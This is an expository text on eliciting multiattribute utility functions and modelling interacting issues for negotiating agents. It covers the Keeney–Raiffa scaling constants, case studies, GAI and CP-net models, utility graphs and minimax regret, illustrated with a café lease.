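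Both questions set issues at their extreme levels, which Keeney and Sicherman consider a major shortcoming. The extremes simplify the arithmetic because the single-issue utilities there are 0 and 1, so most terms of the formula disappear. But people find it hard to judge outcomes at the far ends of a range, and the probability question makes them imagine every issue changing together. Panchal's example uses moderate levels instead. The official is indifferent between ladder trucks arriving after 3 and 8 minutes and trucks arriving after 4 and 5.7 minutes, and also between arrivals after 2 and 6 minutes and arrivals after 3 and 4.2 minutes. These answers give two equations with two unknowns, and solving them gives constants of 0.66 and 0.19.

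### Solving for K

If the constants add up to 1, utility is additive and the interview is nearly over. Otherwise the analyst solves for the interaction constant K. For two issues, the condition 1 + K = (1 + Kk₁)(1 + Kk₂) simplifies to

K = (1 − k₁ − k₂) / (k₁k₂).

The café owner's answers give K = 0.5/0.0625 = 8. If she had said 0.30 both times, K would have been 0.4/0.09, or about 4.4. These small changes in her answers almost halve K but change her utility function much less. The coefficient of *ah* in the formula is Kk₁k₂ = 1 − k₁ − k₂, which falls only from 0.5 to 0.4. K is therefore a poor guide to how precisely an agent knows its principal's preferences.

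For three issues, take a tenant who is negotiating over area, hours and the length of the lease, and whose constants are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The condition is

1 + K = (1 + 0.3K)(1 + 0.2K)(1 + 0.1K).

Multiplying out the right side gives 1 + 0.6K + 0.11K² + 0.006K³. Subtracting 1 + K from both sides and dividing by K, which is not zero because the constants do not add up to 1, leaves

0.006K² + 0.11K − 0.4 = 0.

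The solutions are about 3.11 and −21.4, and K has to be greater than −1, so K is about 3.11. The three issues on their own then account for 0.6 of the utility of the best lease, the three pairs for about 0.34, and the combination of all three for about 0.06. With more issues, the equation has a higher degree, and a computer solves it numerically.

### Why a scaling constant doesn't measure importance

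It is tempting to read k₁ = 0.25 as "floor area has an importance of 0.25". But the constant is the utility of one particular change, from the worst area to the best with the hours at their worst. If the range of either issue changes, so do the constants, even though the owner wants exactly what she wanted before:

| Ranges | k for area | k for hours | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–140 m², 45–85 hours | 0.25 | 0.25 | 8 |
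| 60–100 m², 45–85 hours | 0.20 | 0.40 | 5 |
| 60–140 m², 65–85 hours | 0.57 | 0.14 | 3.5 |

In the second row, the landlord has let the largest unit to somebody else. The best lease still available has a utility of 0.625 on the old scale. The best hours with the smallest area are worth 0.25 on that scale, which is 0.4 of the new maximum. In the third row, the landlord has agreed to at least 65 hours a week. The constant for area is now four times the constant for hours, partly because less is left to gain on hours and partly because extra space is worth more to her once the café can open longer.

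An agent that kept the old constants after the landlord's concession would misjudge the remaining offers. It would rate a lease with 140 square metres and 65 hours at a quarter of the way from the worst remaining lease to the best, when she would rate it at more than halfway. The agent can calculate the new constants from the original formula without interviewing her again, but it has to recalculate all of them.

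The same objection applies to asking a principal to rate issues out of ten. Unless the question specifies the range of each issue, neither the principal nor the agent knows what the rating refers to. Woodward-Clyde's planners made this mistake in 1972, when they assigned weights to the company's objectives without explicitly considering how much each could vary.

### Salmon on the Skeena River

Keeney (1976), in *A Utility Function for Examining Policy Affecting Salmon in the Skeena River*, used the interview to study fishing policy in British Columbia. The Canadian Department of the Environment had to decide who could fish on the Skeena, where, when and by what methods. Keeney used twelve issues to describe a policy's consequences. Net fishermen and lure fishermen each had three: yearly income, days worked and the number of salmon species in the river. The others were the sport and Indigenous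 catches, employment, revenue from recreation, the price of fresh salmon, and government spending. He gave each group its own utility function and combined the groups' utilities with government spending in the department's function.

Ray Hilborn and Carl Walters, two University of British Columbia scientists who were modelling the river's salmon, answered the questions instead of these groups. Each answered as he expected the groups and the department to. Keeney called the results preliminary and said the groups' own utility functions would be needed before any serious evaluation of policy.

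The first difficulty was a failed independence test. The original list also included "freedom", measured by the number of boats fishing in an area. Fishermen would give up more income to avoid crowding if they fished many days than if they fished few, so the trade-off between income and freedom depended on the days worked. Keeney dropped freedom because a preliminary analysis suggested it would make little difference to the choice of policy.

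Hilborn's answers for the net fishermen were these:

| First option | Equally good | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $8,000 for certain | 50-50 chance of $0 or $25,000 | Utility of $8,000 is 0.5 |
| $25,000, 100 days' work, 1 species | 0.8 chance of the best level on all three issues, otherwise the worst | k for income = 0.8 |
| $7,000 and 100 days' work | No income and no work | k for days = 0.36 |
| $3,000 and 1 species | No income and 10 species | k for species = 0.17 |

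The incomes are from fishing alone, but the fishermen also had other income, including government aid. The constants add up to 1.33, so the function is multiplicative and K is about −0.73. The issues are substitutes, so a high income makes up for much of a hard year's drawbacks.

Keeney then checked the answers in several ways. For income, he asked for the certainty equivalent of a 50-50 chance of $0 or $8,000. Hilborn said $3,000, which Keeney thought quite consistent, although an exponential curve through the earlier points gives about $3,500. Keeney also asked a version of the 50-50 question that tests for additive independence, and Hilborn's choice implied that the constants add up to more than 1, as they do. Finally, Hilborn judged 75 days' work with one species to be as good as 100 days with ten, which gives a second estimate of the ratio between the constants for species and days.

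These checks compare Hilborn's answers only with one another. A companion study, *Differing Goals of Salmon Management on the Skeena River*, had people assess proposals for increasing the salmon stock both by decision analysis and by intuition, and the two methods gave different results. The disagreement doesn't show which method was wrong, since a formula can misstate what people want and people judging by intuition can overlook some of the issues. Healey (1984) later went back to a simple linear utility model for the Skeena salmon and the New England herring, partly because it was easier to understand.

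### Goals at Woodward-Clyde

Woodward-Clyde wanted a utility function to help its managers discuss the company's purpose, rather than to make a particular decision. Its 1972 planning committee had already scored the company with a weighted sum of twelve measures. Besides noting the missing ranges, Keeney objected that the committee had estimated the score for each measure directly and separately, that the total could not help evaluate policies with uncertain results, and that an additive score could not show where objectives overlapped.

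The independence tests changed the list of issues. Keeney and Nair considered treating pay rises for senior principals, for junior principals and associates, and for candidates for associate as three separate issues. But how much retained earnings it seemed reasonable to give up for the candidates' rises depended on what the other two groups received, because the company wanted to treat all three groups fairly. So Keeney and Nair kept pay as a single issue and trusted the managers to bear fairness in mind. They also merged two measures of the retirement plan, and dropped a measure of attracting shareholders' investment because other measures covered it. Ten issues remained. Bonuses overlapped somewhat with basic pay, but after considerable checking Keeney and Nair accepted independence as a reasonable approximation.

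The single-issue function for staff training rose to a peak and then fell. The company measured training by counting a bachelor's degree as 1, a master's as 2 and a doctorate as 3, and taking the average. The 1972 committee had put the ideal at 2.25, but Nair chose 2.1 after seeing in a table of possible staff mixes how many doctorates 2.25 would require. He and Keeney also narrowed the range from 1–3 to 1.5–2.5, because a firm near either extreme would no longer have resembled Woodward-Clyde.

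To rank the scaling constants, Nair imagined every issue at its worst level and said which one he would most like to raise to its best. He chose retained earnings first and training second. He then answered nine trade-off questions, like the one between earnings and the retirement plan, which set the ratios between the constants. The last question, which Keeney considered difficult, was about probability. Nair said that having the best retained earnings and everything else at its worst was as good as a 0.67 chance of having everything at its best. When the figures covered a single year instead of a three-year average, his answer was 0.75, since a company with cash can recover from one bad year more easily than from three.

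With 0.67 for retained earnings, the ten constants added up to 4.505, so the function was multiplicative with K close to −1. Keeney described this as a high degree of complementarity, but such issues are usually called strong substitutes. He reported the committee's view that a company with high retained earnings can "take care of" its other goals. For example, the retirement plan's constant is 0.66 × 0.67, or about 0.44, so the best plan adds 0.44 if everything else is at its worst, but only about 0.15 if retained earnings are already at their best.

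All the constants depended on the 0.67, so Keeney calculated what other values would imply for further choices. Nair looked at the results and kept his answer. Keeney later interviewed the other members of the planning committee, and with minor changes they arrived at a joint function. One of them said that making trade-offs had always been "somewhat fuzzy" until then. The study doesn't show that the company made better decisions as a result.

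### What early software automated

Keeney and Sicherman wrote their program, MUFCAP, to do the arithmetic and give people immediate feedback. A user entered the issues, their ranges, the single-issue functions and the scaling constants, and the program solved for K. It could then calculate expected utilities, draw indifference curves and show how the ranking of the alternatives changed with the constants. Keeney had needed specially written programs to do this for a study of Mexico City airport sites.

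MUFCAP could also do without the gamble over all the issues. The user entered pairs of outcomes that she found equally good, and the program worked out which constants they implied. The café shows how this is possible. Suppose the owner's agent already knows that her utility for each issue alone is a straight line. She says that the best area with the worst hours is as good as the best hours with the worst area, so the two constants are equal. The agent then asks: "If you had 100 square metres instead of 140, how many hours a week would you need to be as well off as with 140 square metres and 45 hours?" She says 55, which is h = 0.25. With k for both constants, the formula gives

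k = 0.5k + 0.25k + K × 0.125k².

So Kk = 2, and since 1 + K = (1 + Kk)² = 9, K is 8 and k is 0.25, as before.

Sure trade-offs can reveal K because they are combined with the earlier gambles on single issues. Choices between certain leases alone can't distinguish this owner from one with additive, logarithmic utility, who would give the same answers about trade-offs. But the other owner's certainty equivalents would produce logarithmic curves, and the same calculation would then give K = 0. Asking about sure trade-offs is easier on the owner but no less sensitive to error. If she had said 57 hours instead of 55, K would be about 4.4, the same as if she had answered 0.30 to both probability questions.

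MUFCAP did not test independence, and Keeney and Sicherman listed help with this as a future improvement. By default, the program used straight-line utilities, equal constants and an additive form. A café owner who stopped after entering her issues would therefore have been using the same equal-weight sum that overvalues a large shop with short hours.

### When the answers are imprecise

Few people can say whether they mean 0.25 or 0.28, so Nishizaki, Katagiri and Hayashida, in *Sensitivity analysis incorporating fuzzy evaluation for scaling constants of multiattribute utility functions*, ask for a range around each answer. From these ranges they calculate a range for each scaling constant, and a computer searches for constants that would reverse the choice. If it finds such constants within the calculated ranges, the choice is sensitive to the imprecision. The search is approximate, so finding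 none is good evidence, but not proof, that no constants within the ranges would reverse the choice.

They illustrate the method with two invented problems that use the same five issues and the same answers. In the first, the better option has a utility of 0.826 and the other 0.812. The computer found a reversal of this order, but it requires one constant to be about 0.41. The person puts that constant between 0.48 and 0.53, so the choice stands. In the second, the utilities are 0.8127 and 0.8124, and small changes to the constants within the person's ranges reverse the order. But even then the options differ by only about 0.0002, so the person would lose almost no utility by choosing the wrong one.

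Suppose the café owner can say only that each of her two probabilities lies between 0.2 and 0.3. K could be anywhere from 4.4 to 15, but several of her decisions stay the same across that range. The balanced lease, with a = 0.5 and h = 0.5, always beats the lopsided one, with a = 1 and h = 0.1. The large shop with the worst hours is never worth more than her reservation value of 0.3. The balanced lease is worth between 0.35 and 0.40, so the choice between it and a 37 per cent chance of the best lease depends on her exact answers. Her agent should ask her to be more precise only if it faces a choice that depends on them.

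### From the interview to the negotiating table

Raiffa applied the method to bargaining in *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982), and he and Keeney returned to the subject in a 1991 chapter on structuring values for negotiations over several issues. Before the talks, a negotiator lists the issues and their possible levels, gives each level a number of points and keeps the list private. A package's score is the sum of its points. During the talks, she can see how many points she would lose by conceding on one issue, how many she would need to gain on another to make up for it, and whether the package is still better than no deal.

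A scoring sheet of this kind is an additive value function, so it ranks packages with certain outcomes correctly only if the issues are preferentially independent. Panchal's summary of Keeney and Raiffa's book lists four options if utility independence fails: define new issues for which it holds, ask for the utilities of individual outcomes and interpolate between them, apply the independence results to only part of the range, or find a more general formula based on weaker assumptions. On the café owner's scoring sheet, the first option could mean combining area and hours into one row.

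Keeney and Sicherman's program offered an alternative, nesting one utility function inside another. Each nested function adds a scaling constant, so the trade-off between two issues can depend on a third. The café owner needs this once rent is negotiable. The extra area adds 0.25 of utility at the worst hours, when she would pay £200 a month for it, and 0.75 at the best hours, when she would pay £600. In both cases she would pay £8 a month for each 0.01 of utility. Her agent can therefore keep the multiplicative function for area and hours, multiply the result by £800 and subtract the monthly rent. The total correctly ranks all leases whose terms are certain.

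## What if some issues interact and others do not?

The multiplicative form, with its single interaction constant K, cannot represent the tenant mentioned earlier, for whom floor area (a) and opening hours (h) are complements while a terrace (t) and a large front window (w) are substitutes. She wants the terrace and the window to attract passers-by, and either one would do most of that. With each issue scored from 0 to 1, her utility is

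u = 0.2a + 0.2h + 0.3t + 0.3w + 0.2ah − 0.2tw.

Her scaling constants are 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, which add up to 1. An analyst who skipped the independence tests would conclude that K is 0 and her utility is additive, when in fact two interactions cancel at the best lease. A lease with the best area and hours but no terrace or window is worth 0.6 to her, and one with a terrace and window but the worst area and hours is worth 0.4. The additive score swaps the two values, so her agent would choose the wrong lease. The tests would have revealed the problem because the area she would give up for a terrace depends on the hours.

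### A constant for every combination

The *multilinear* form gives every combination of issues its own constant. For three issues it is

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k₃u₃ + k₁₂u₁u₂ + k₁₃u₁u₃ + k₂₃u₂u₃ + k₁₂₃u₁u₂u₃.

Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013) explain in *Multiattribute Utility Theory* that this form follows if each issue is utility independent of all the others. The multiplicative form needs further conditions on groups of issues, and the tenant's preferences violate those.

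When each issue is utility independent of the others, the agent can calculate a person's utility for any lease from the single-issue functions and the utilities of the "corner" leases, in which each issue is at either its best or its worst level. With n issues there are 2ⁿ corners. The best and worst leases have utilities of 1 and 0 by definition, so the agent has to ask about the other 2ⁿ − 2, which is 2 corners for two issues, 14 for four and 1,022 for ten.

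Each corner requires one probability question of the kind Keeney asked Nair. Suppose the tenant says that the best area and hours, with no terrace or window, are as good as a 0.6 chance of the best lease. Subtracting the two single-issue constants gives the constant for the pair, 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.2. Four issues have eleven possible interactions (six pairs, four groups of three and one of four), but nine of hers are zero, so most of the other questions would be unnecessary. Abdellaoui and Gonzales think this complexity is why Keeney advises using the simpler forms for four or more issues.

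### Terms for the issues that interact

A better model for this tenant would have joint terms only for the issues that interact. *Generalized additive independence* (GAI), whose foundations Fishburn described in 1967, allows this. Under GAI, utility is a sum of terms over possibly overlapping groups of issues. The principal's ranking of gambles then depends only on the probabilities of the combinations within each group.

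The café owner's lease is an example once it includes the terrace and the rent:

u = f(area, hours) + g(hours, terrace) + r(rent).

Let the units be pounds of monthly rent, and assume that she judges gambles by their average on this scale. Before the rent is subtracted, the leases are worth these amounts to her, compared with the smallest area, the shortest hours and no terrace:

| | Short hours, no terrace | Long hours, no terrace | Short hours, terrace | Long hours, terrace |
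|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest area | £0 | £200 | −£100 | £400 |
| Largest area | £200 | £800 | £100 | £1,000 |

The extra area adds £200 at short hours and £600 at long hours, with or without a terrace. The terrace takes away £100 at short hours and adds £200 at long hours, whatever the area. So hours interact with both area and terrace, but area and terrace do not interact with each other.

A graph can show this pattern, with a dot for each issue and a line between any two that share a term. Hours has lines to area and the terrace, while rent has none. Every path from area to the terrace passes through hours, so hours *separates* them. *Graphical Models for Preference and Utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013; first published in 1995) defines what such graphs mean. As *CP-nets* (2011) summarises the result, if one set of issues separates two other sets in the graph, those two are additive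 independent once the separating issues are fixed.

The agent can test this with the 50-50 question from before, provided it fixes the hours:

- a 50-50 chance of the largest area with a terrace or the smallest area without one;
- a 50-50 chance of the largest area without a terrace or the smallest area with one.

At long hours both gambles are worth £600 to her, and at short hours both are worth £50. If she had too few staff to serve both a large room and a terrace, she would prefer the second gamble. The graph would then need a line between area and the terrace, and the agent would need a term covering all three issues.

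Bacchus and Grove took the idea from Bayesian networks, which are graphs of how uncertain events depend on one another. People can often say which events are related before they can give any probabilities. An agent could likewise ask the owner which terms of the lease affect each other before asking for numbers. In *GAI Networks for Utility Elicitation*, Gonzales and Perny build a related graph whose nodes are groups of issues. For the café, the graph would link the group of area and hours to the group of hours and terrace because both include hours. Their procedure uses this graph to choose which questions to ask.

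### Filling in the terms

The agent cannot simply ask the owner for the value of f at the largest area and long hours, because the question has no single answer. Adding £100 to every value of f at long hours and subtracting £100 from every value of g at long hours would leave the total value of every lease unchanged. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) identifies this as the main difference between asking questions for a GAI model and for an additive one.

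The agent can solve this by choosing a reference level for each issue and asking about one group at a time, with the neighbouring issues at their reference levels. Suppose the reference lease has the smallest area, short hours and no terrace. To learn about area and hours, the agent could ask: "There will be no terrace. You can have the largest area with short hours, or enter a draw. If you win, you get the largest area with long hours, and if you lose, you get the smallest area with short hours. What chance of winning would make the draw just as good?" She says 0.25, and she gives the same answer when the guaranteed option is the smallest area with long hours.

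When it asks about hours and the terrace, the agent tells her to assume the smallest area. The best combination in this group is long hours with a terrace, and the worst is short hours with a terrace. She says short hours without a terrace are as good as a 0.2 chance of the best combination, and long hours without a terrace are as good as a 0.6 chance. None of these questions mentions rent, because rent shares no term with the other issues.

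The answers place each combination between the best and worst in its own group. The agent still has to put the groups on a common scale, and here it can use rent. She would pay £800 a month more to go from the worst combination of area and hours to the best, and £500 more to go from the worst combination of hours and terrace to the best. The agent can now calculate what long hours are worth to her in a small shop without a terrace from either set of answers. The first gives 0.25 × £800 = £200, and the second gives (0.6 − 0.2) × £500 = £200. If the two amounts had differed, the agent would have known that at least one answer was wrong.

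Adding the two sets of answers counts some of the value of long hours twice. The largest area with long hours is worth £800 without a terrace, and long hours with a terrace are worth £400 in the smallest area. The sum is £1,200, but the lease with all three is worth only £1,000. The agent has to subtract the £200 for long hours alone, because it is part of both figures:

value of all three = £800 + £400 − £200 = £1,000.

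This subtraction works only if both groups use the same reference lease. Suppose the agent had assumed the *largest* area when it asked about hours and the terrace. Long hours with a terrace would then be worth £800 more than short hours without one, since long hours add £600 in a large shop. The same calculation would give £800 + £800 − £200 = £1,400, which overstates the lease's value by £400 a month.

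The questionnaire in *GAI Networks for Utility Elicitation* uses gambles over completely specified outcomes, so each question would state the area, hours, terrace and rent. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas, 2012) instead uses "local" questions like those above, which mention only one group and its neighbours. The difference is small with four issues, but in a contract with forty, questions over complete outcomes would require the owner to keep all forty terms in mind even when only two were being asked about.

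GAI also reduces how much the agent has to find out. If area, hours and rent have ten levels each and the terrace is a yes-or-no issue, there are 2,000 possible leases. The model needs only 120 values: 100 for area and hours, ten for the effect of the terrace at each level of hours, and ten for rent. It needs fewer if the agent can assume that some of them lie on a straight line. But if the agent's graph lacks a line between two issues that interact, the agent will never ask about that interaction. The owner's answers to the local questions may not reveal the mistake, because they can still agree with one another.

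### Limiting the size of the groups

GAI requires the agent to know which issues interact. A *k-additive* function instead limits how many issues can interact at once. In *Multiagent Resource Allocation in k-additive Domains*, Chevaleyre, Endriss and colleagues define it for bundles of items, where a person either gets each item or does not. Every group of up to k items has a coefficient, and the utility of a bundle is the sum of the coefficients of the groups it contains. If k is 1, the function is additive. If k is 2, it also has coefficients for pairs, as Robu and Klein's formula for a buyer does. If k equals the number of items, the function can represent any preferences over bundles, including reversals.

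A 2-additive function over ten yes-or-no issues has 10 coefficients for single issues and 45 for pairs, compared with more than a thousand if groups of every size may interact. Chevaleyre and colleagues argue that a small k is often reasonable, because the larger a bundle is, the harder it is to estimate what having all of it together adds. They also expect that dropping the coefficients for the largest groups will often do little harm.

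But some simple preferences need every coefficient. Suppose a café has room for only one coffee machine. Any one of the ten on offer is worth 1, but a deal that includes more than one is worth 0. Listing the bundles that have value takes ten entries, while the k-additive form needs 1,023 coefficients, with 1 for each machine, −2 for each pair, 3 for each group of three, and so on. A 2-additive approximation would get pairs right, but it would score three machines at 3 − 6 = −3 instead of 0. An agent would do better to record a simple rule such as "one machine only".

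### Minimums instead of products

The *Choquet integral*, which takes its name from the mathematician Gustave Choquet, also gives a score to every combination of issues, but it uses minimums where the multilinear form uses products. For the café's area and hours, it would be

u = 0.25a + 0.25h + 0.5 min(a, h).

This agrees with the original café formula at all four extreme leases, but not in between. The balanced lease, with a = 0.5 and h = 0.5, now scores 0.5 instead of 0.375. The minimum suits an owner who is limited by whichever is scarcer, area or hours. When h = 0.5, extra area adds value at a rate of 0.75 until a reaches 0.5, and at 0.25 after that.

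To use the Choquet integral, the agent has to know how levels on different issues compare. Whether area or hours is the bottleneck depends on whether 100 square metres is a better area than 60 hours a week is an opening time. The product form doesn't need this comparison. The general Choquet integral also needs as many numbers as the multilinear form, 2ⁿ − 2, though an analyst can restrict it to interactions between pairs of issues. The usual version assumes that improving an issue never lowers the score, so it cannot represent the terrace example.

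The agent could easily mistake one form for the other. With the minimum, a 50-50 gamble between the smallest and largest areas is as good as a = 0.5 at both the shortest and the longest hours, so the preferences would pass the interview's test for utility independence. At intermediate hours, though, the gamble is only as good as a = 0.33, or about 87 square metres instead of 100. Abdellaoui and Gonzales recommend running the test at three evenly spaced levels of the other issue, which would reveal the difference here.

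### Rankings without strengths

Unlike these models, which all need numbers, a *conditional preference network*, or CP-net, needs only rankings. It is a graph in which an arrow from one issue to another means that the preferred level of the second depends on the level of the first. Each issue has a table that ranks its levels, all else being equal, for every combination of levels of the issues with arrows pointing to it.

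The café owner could describe her CP-net in a minute. She prefers more area and longer hours. She prefers a terrace if the hours are long and no terrace if they are short, so the net has one arrow, from hours to the terrace. *Negotiating with Qualitative Preferences* (Aydoğan, 2011) explains that finding the best outcome is simple as long as the arrows form no loops. The agent first picks the best level of each issue that has no arrows pointing to it. It then follows the arrows, picking the best level of each remaining issue given the choices already made. For the café, it chooses the largest area and long hours, and then the terrace.

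A CP-net can therefore record a reversal, which neither a weighted sum nor the usual Choquet integral can do. But it has no arrow between area and hours, because more area is always better and the hours only change how much better. The café owner and the owner who mainly needs to cover a loan have the same CP-net for these two issues, although area and hours are complements for one and substitutes for the other.

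CP-nets also leave many pairs of offers unranked. An agent can conclude that one offer is better than another only if it can get from the worse to the better by improving one issue at a time. It cannot rank a large shop with short hours against a small shop with long hours, because each is better on a different issue. *Using and Learning GAI-Decompositions for Representing Ordinal Rankings* points out that CP-nets without loops cannot represent most complete rankings of outcomes, whereas GAI models can. A CP-net also does not represent preferences over gambles, so the agent cannot use it to decide whether to wait for a better offer.

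Aydoğan nevertheless favours CP-nets for negotiation because she considers rankings more natural for people, who are generally unwilling to give numbers. To handle the missing comparisons, she uses rules of thumb to turn the partial ranking into estimated utilities, so that an agent can use an ordinary negotiation strategy. The estimates rest partly on assumptions about the principal, and two people with the same CP-net get the same estimates even if they would choose differently.

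*UCP-nets* attach a utility to each entry in a CP-net's tables, which makes them a kind of GAI model. In one of Aydoğan's examples, a wine scores 4.0 for being rosé, 0.95 for being a Californian rosé and 0.90 for being an off-dry rosé, for a total of 5.85. The utilities must be consistent with the CP-net's rankings. Here, colour affects the preferences on region and sweetness, and one way to guarantee consistency is to make any change of colour matter at least as much as the largest changes in region and sweetness combined.

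The models compare as follows:

| Model | What it can express | What the agent must ask | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative | Interaction in one direction among all issues | One constant per issue | Complements and substitutes in the same deal |
| Multilinear | A separate interaction for every combination | 2ⁿ − 2 constants | Reversals, and any other case where utility independence fails |
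| GAI | Any interaction within the chosen groups | Which issues interact, then values for each group | Interactions between issues that share no group |
| k-additive | Any interaction among up to k yes-or-no issues | One number per group of up to k issues | Interactions among more than k issues |
| Choquet integral | Complements, substitutes and bottlenecks | A score for each combination, and how levels compare across issues | Reversals, in the usual version |
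| CP-net | Reversals and other conditional rankings | A ranking of each issue's levels for each relevant condition | Strength of preference, attitudes to gambles and many comparisons |

The multiplicative and multilinear forms also need a utility function for each issue, as in the Keeney–Raiffa interview. GAI fits the café lease best because the owner's preferences include a reversal, a pair of complements and an issue that interacts with no other.

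### Bargaining over linked issues

Interactions between issues affect how agents can bargain as well as what they need to know. Chevaleyre and colleagues consider agents that exchange items and can pay each other compensation. If everyone's utility is additive, the agents can trade one item at a time, accept only deals that benefit everyone involved, and always reach the allocation with the highest total utility. When pairs of items interact, trading this way may not reach that allocation.

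In one of their examples, Agent A gains 4 from having items 1 and 3 together, B gains 3 from items 1 and 2, and C gains 2 from items 3 and 4. A starts with items 1 and 3, and B with items 2 and 4, so the total is 4. The best total is 5, with items 1 and 2 going to B and items 3 and 4 to C, but reaching it requires three items to change hands at once. Any smaller exchange fails to raise the total, so no payments could make it worthwhile for everyone involved. The café owner faces a similar obstacle if her agent and the landlord settle one issue at a time, because she would refuse a terrace with short hours even if she would pay well for a terrace and long hours together.

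One way to keep separate bargaining possible is to replace the utility function with an additive one that is accurate near the deal the agent expects. Hindriks, Jonker and Tykhonov (2006) proposed doing this by averaging over the interacting issues, with most weight on the likeliest outcomes. Suppose the café owner's agent expects a deal near a = 0.5 and h = 0.8. At those hours extra area is worth 0.65, and at that area extra hours are worth 0.5, so the agent uses

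u ≈ 0.65a + 0.5h − 0.2.

The approximation's error is half the product of the lease's distances from the expected deal in area and in hours. For a lease with a = 0.6 and h = 0.9, the approximation gives 0.64 and the true utility is 0.645. For the largest area with the worst hours, it gives 0.45 but the true utility is 0.25, so the agent would wrongly accept a lease below her reservation value of 0.3. It is therefore safest for the agent to evaluate a lease with the full function before signing it.

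### Utility graphs

Robu, Somefun and La Poutré (2005), in *Modeling Complex Multi-Issue Negotiations Using Utility Graphs*, represent the interactions with a *utility graph*, which has a dot for each item and lines between items that affect each other's value. Their example is the buyer described earlier, for whom two substitute items are worth $7 and $5 alone but only $7 together. Two further items, 3 and 4, each add $4 if the buyer also has item 2. Each item costs the seller $2.

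A seller who considers each item separately would offer items 1 and 2, because items 3 and 4 are worth nothing alone. That pair is worth $7 to the buyer and costs the seller $4, so the *gains from trade*, the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, are $3. Items 2, 3 and 4 together are worth $13 and cost $6, so the gains are $7. Although item 1 is the most valuable item alone, adding it to those three increases the buyer's value by only $2, which is what it costs the seller.

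In their experiments, a seller's agent negotiates with a buyer over the price of a bundle and which of 50 items it includes. The seller does not know the buyer's utility function. The agent starts with a graph of all the interactions between items that any buyer's utility function might contain, which could come from past sales or from experts. After each counter-offer, for each cluster of related items, the agent raises its estimate for the combination the buyer just asked for and lowers its estimates for the others. It then proposes the bundle with the highest estimated gains from trade and gradually lowers its price.

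Robu and colleagues ran 2,400 simulated negotiations, varying how much more the buyer valued the items than the seller and how strongly the items interacted. Even with the strongest interactions, the agreed bundles achieved around 97 per cent of the greatest possible gains from trade. The researchers contrast their method with an earlier one that assumed no knowledge of the interactions and took about 2,000 steps to settle 50 issues. However, their seller started with considerable information about the buyer. Its graph always contained every real interaction, and its initial estimates were correct on average across buyers, though often far off for a particular one. The graph also belongs to the seller, although it describes the buyer's preferences. In a lease negotiation, the landlord's agent would be working out from the owner's counter-offers which terms she wants together.

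### Splitting the graph

A graph also speeds up the search for a good deal. In the café's graph, once the agent fixes the hours, it can choose the best area and the best terrace option separately. It does this for each level of hours and then compares the results. The issues that the agent has to fix, here only the hours, are the *cut-set*.

Robu and Klein apply this to negotiations with a mediator, a program that looks for the deal with the highest combined utility for the two sides. With 21 yes-or-no issues, there are 2,097,152 possible deals. If fixing one issue splits the rest into two groups of ten, the mediator needs only 2 × (2¹⁰ + 2¹⁰) = 4,096 evaluations. Each further issue in the cut-set doubles the number of settings to try, so the mediator needs a small cut-set that still splits the graph into small parts.

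The shape of the graph largely determines whether this is possible. Robu and Klein generated graphs with 50 issues and 50 interacting pairs, and used graph-splitting software to divide them:

| Type of graph | Average evaluations needed | Issues in the cut-set |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-free (a few issues have many links) | 60,669 | 2–4 |
| Small-world (mostly links between neighbours) | 142,336 | 4–5 |
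| Random | 806,912 | 8–10 |

They expect real preferences to resemble the easier graphs because scale-free networks are common in commerce and on the web. This is an argument by analogy, since they did not measure anyone's preferences. Their method gains little if almost every issue interacts with almost every other.

The evaluations in the table are *value queries*, each of which returns the exact utility of a deal. Robu and Klein also tested *comparison queries*, which only reveal which of two deals is better. People usually find comparing deals easier than putting a number on one, but on scale-free graphs the mediator needed 4 to 5.5 times as many comparison queries as value queries.

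No person could answer this many queries of either kind. At ten seconds each, 60,669 answers would take a week without breaks, and the comparisons would take about a month or more. Every query in the study is a call to a simulated utility function, so the results show how quickly software can search for a deal when it already has a model of each side's preferences, or can query one as often as needed.

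A utility function with 50 yes-or-no issues and 50 interacting pairs has only 100 coefficients, which a patient principal might supply over several sessions. But the simulated mediator had the list of interacting pairs from the start, while an agent working for a person would have to identify them among 1,225 possible pairs.

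## Which questions should an agent ask?

Few principals would have the patience to supply every number in a model with a hundred coefficients, and an agent seldom needs them all. Craig Boutilier gives two reasons in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (2002). Some outcomes are impossible in the situation at hand, so their utilities don't affect the decision. If the landlord's building has no terrace, for example, the café owner's agent has no reason to ask her about one. Other utilities affect the decision so little that learning them isn't worth the effort.

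The agent should therefore look for gaps in its knowledge that could change what it does. Suppose it knows that area and hours matter equally to the owner, but not how strongly they interact. Her utility is

u = ((1 − c)/2)(a + h) + c·ah,

where c could be anything from 0 to 0.5. At c = 0 this is the equal-weight sum, and at c = 0.5 it is the original café formula. The landlord is willing to sign either of two leases. The lopsided one offers 140 square metres and 49 hours a week (a = 1, h = 0.1), and the balanced one offers 100 square metres and 65 hours (a = 0.5, h = 0.5). The first is worth 0.55 − 0.45c to her and the second 0.5 − 0.25c. They tie at c = 0.25. Below that she is better off with the lopsided lease, and above it with the balanced one.

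### Limiting the worst mistake

*Regret* is the utility a person loses by taking one option when another would have been better for her. The agent doesn't know her utility function, but it can work out the largest regret that her answers so far leave possible. Let U be the set of utility functions consistent with those answers. The largest regret from choosing x when y was available is

R(x, y) = max over u in U of [u(y) − u(x)].

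The *maximum regret* of x is the largest R(x, y) over the available options y. The *minimax regret* rule chooses the option whose maximum regret is smallest. It needs no probabilities, and it guarantees that the principal loses no more than this smallest maximum regret, as long as her true utility function is in U.

For the two leases, the maximum regret is 0.05 either way. The lopsided lease is worse by that much if c is 0.5, and the balanced one if c is 0. But suppose the agent can also get a compromise of 124 square metres and 55 hours (a = 0.8, h = 0.25):

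| Lease | c = 0 | c = 0.25 | c = 0.5 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | 0.550 | 0.438 | 0.325 | 0.050 |
| Balanced | 0.500 | 0.438 | 0.375 | 0.050 |
| Compromise | 0.525 | 0.444 | 0.363 | 0.025 |

The compromise halves the maximum regret without the agent asking any questions. An agent that can design its own offers may therefore need to ask fewer questions than one that has to pick from a fixed list.

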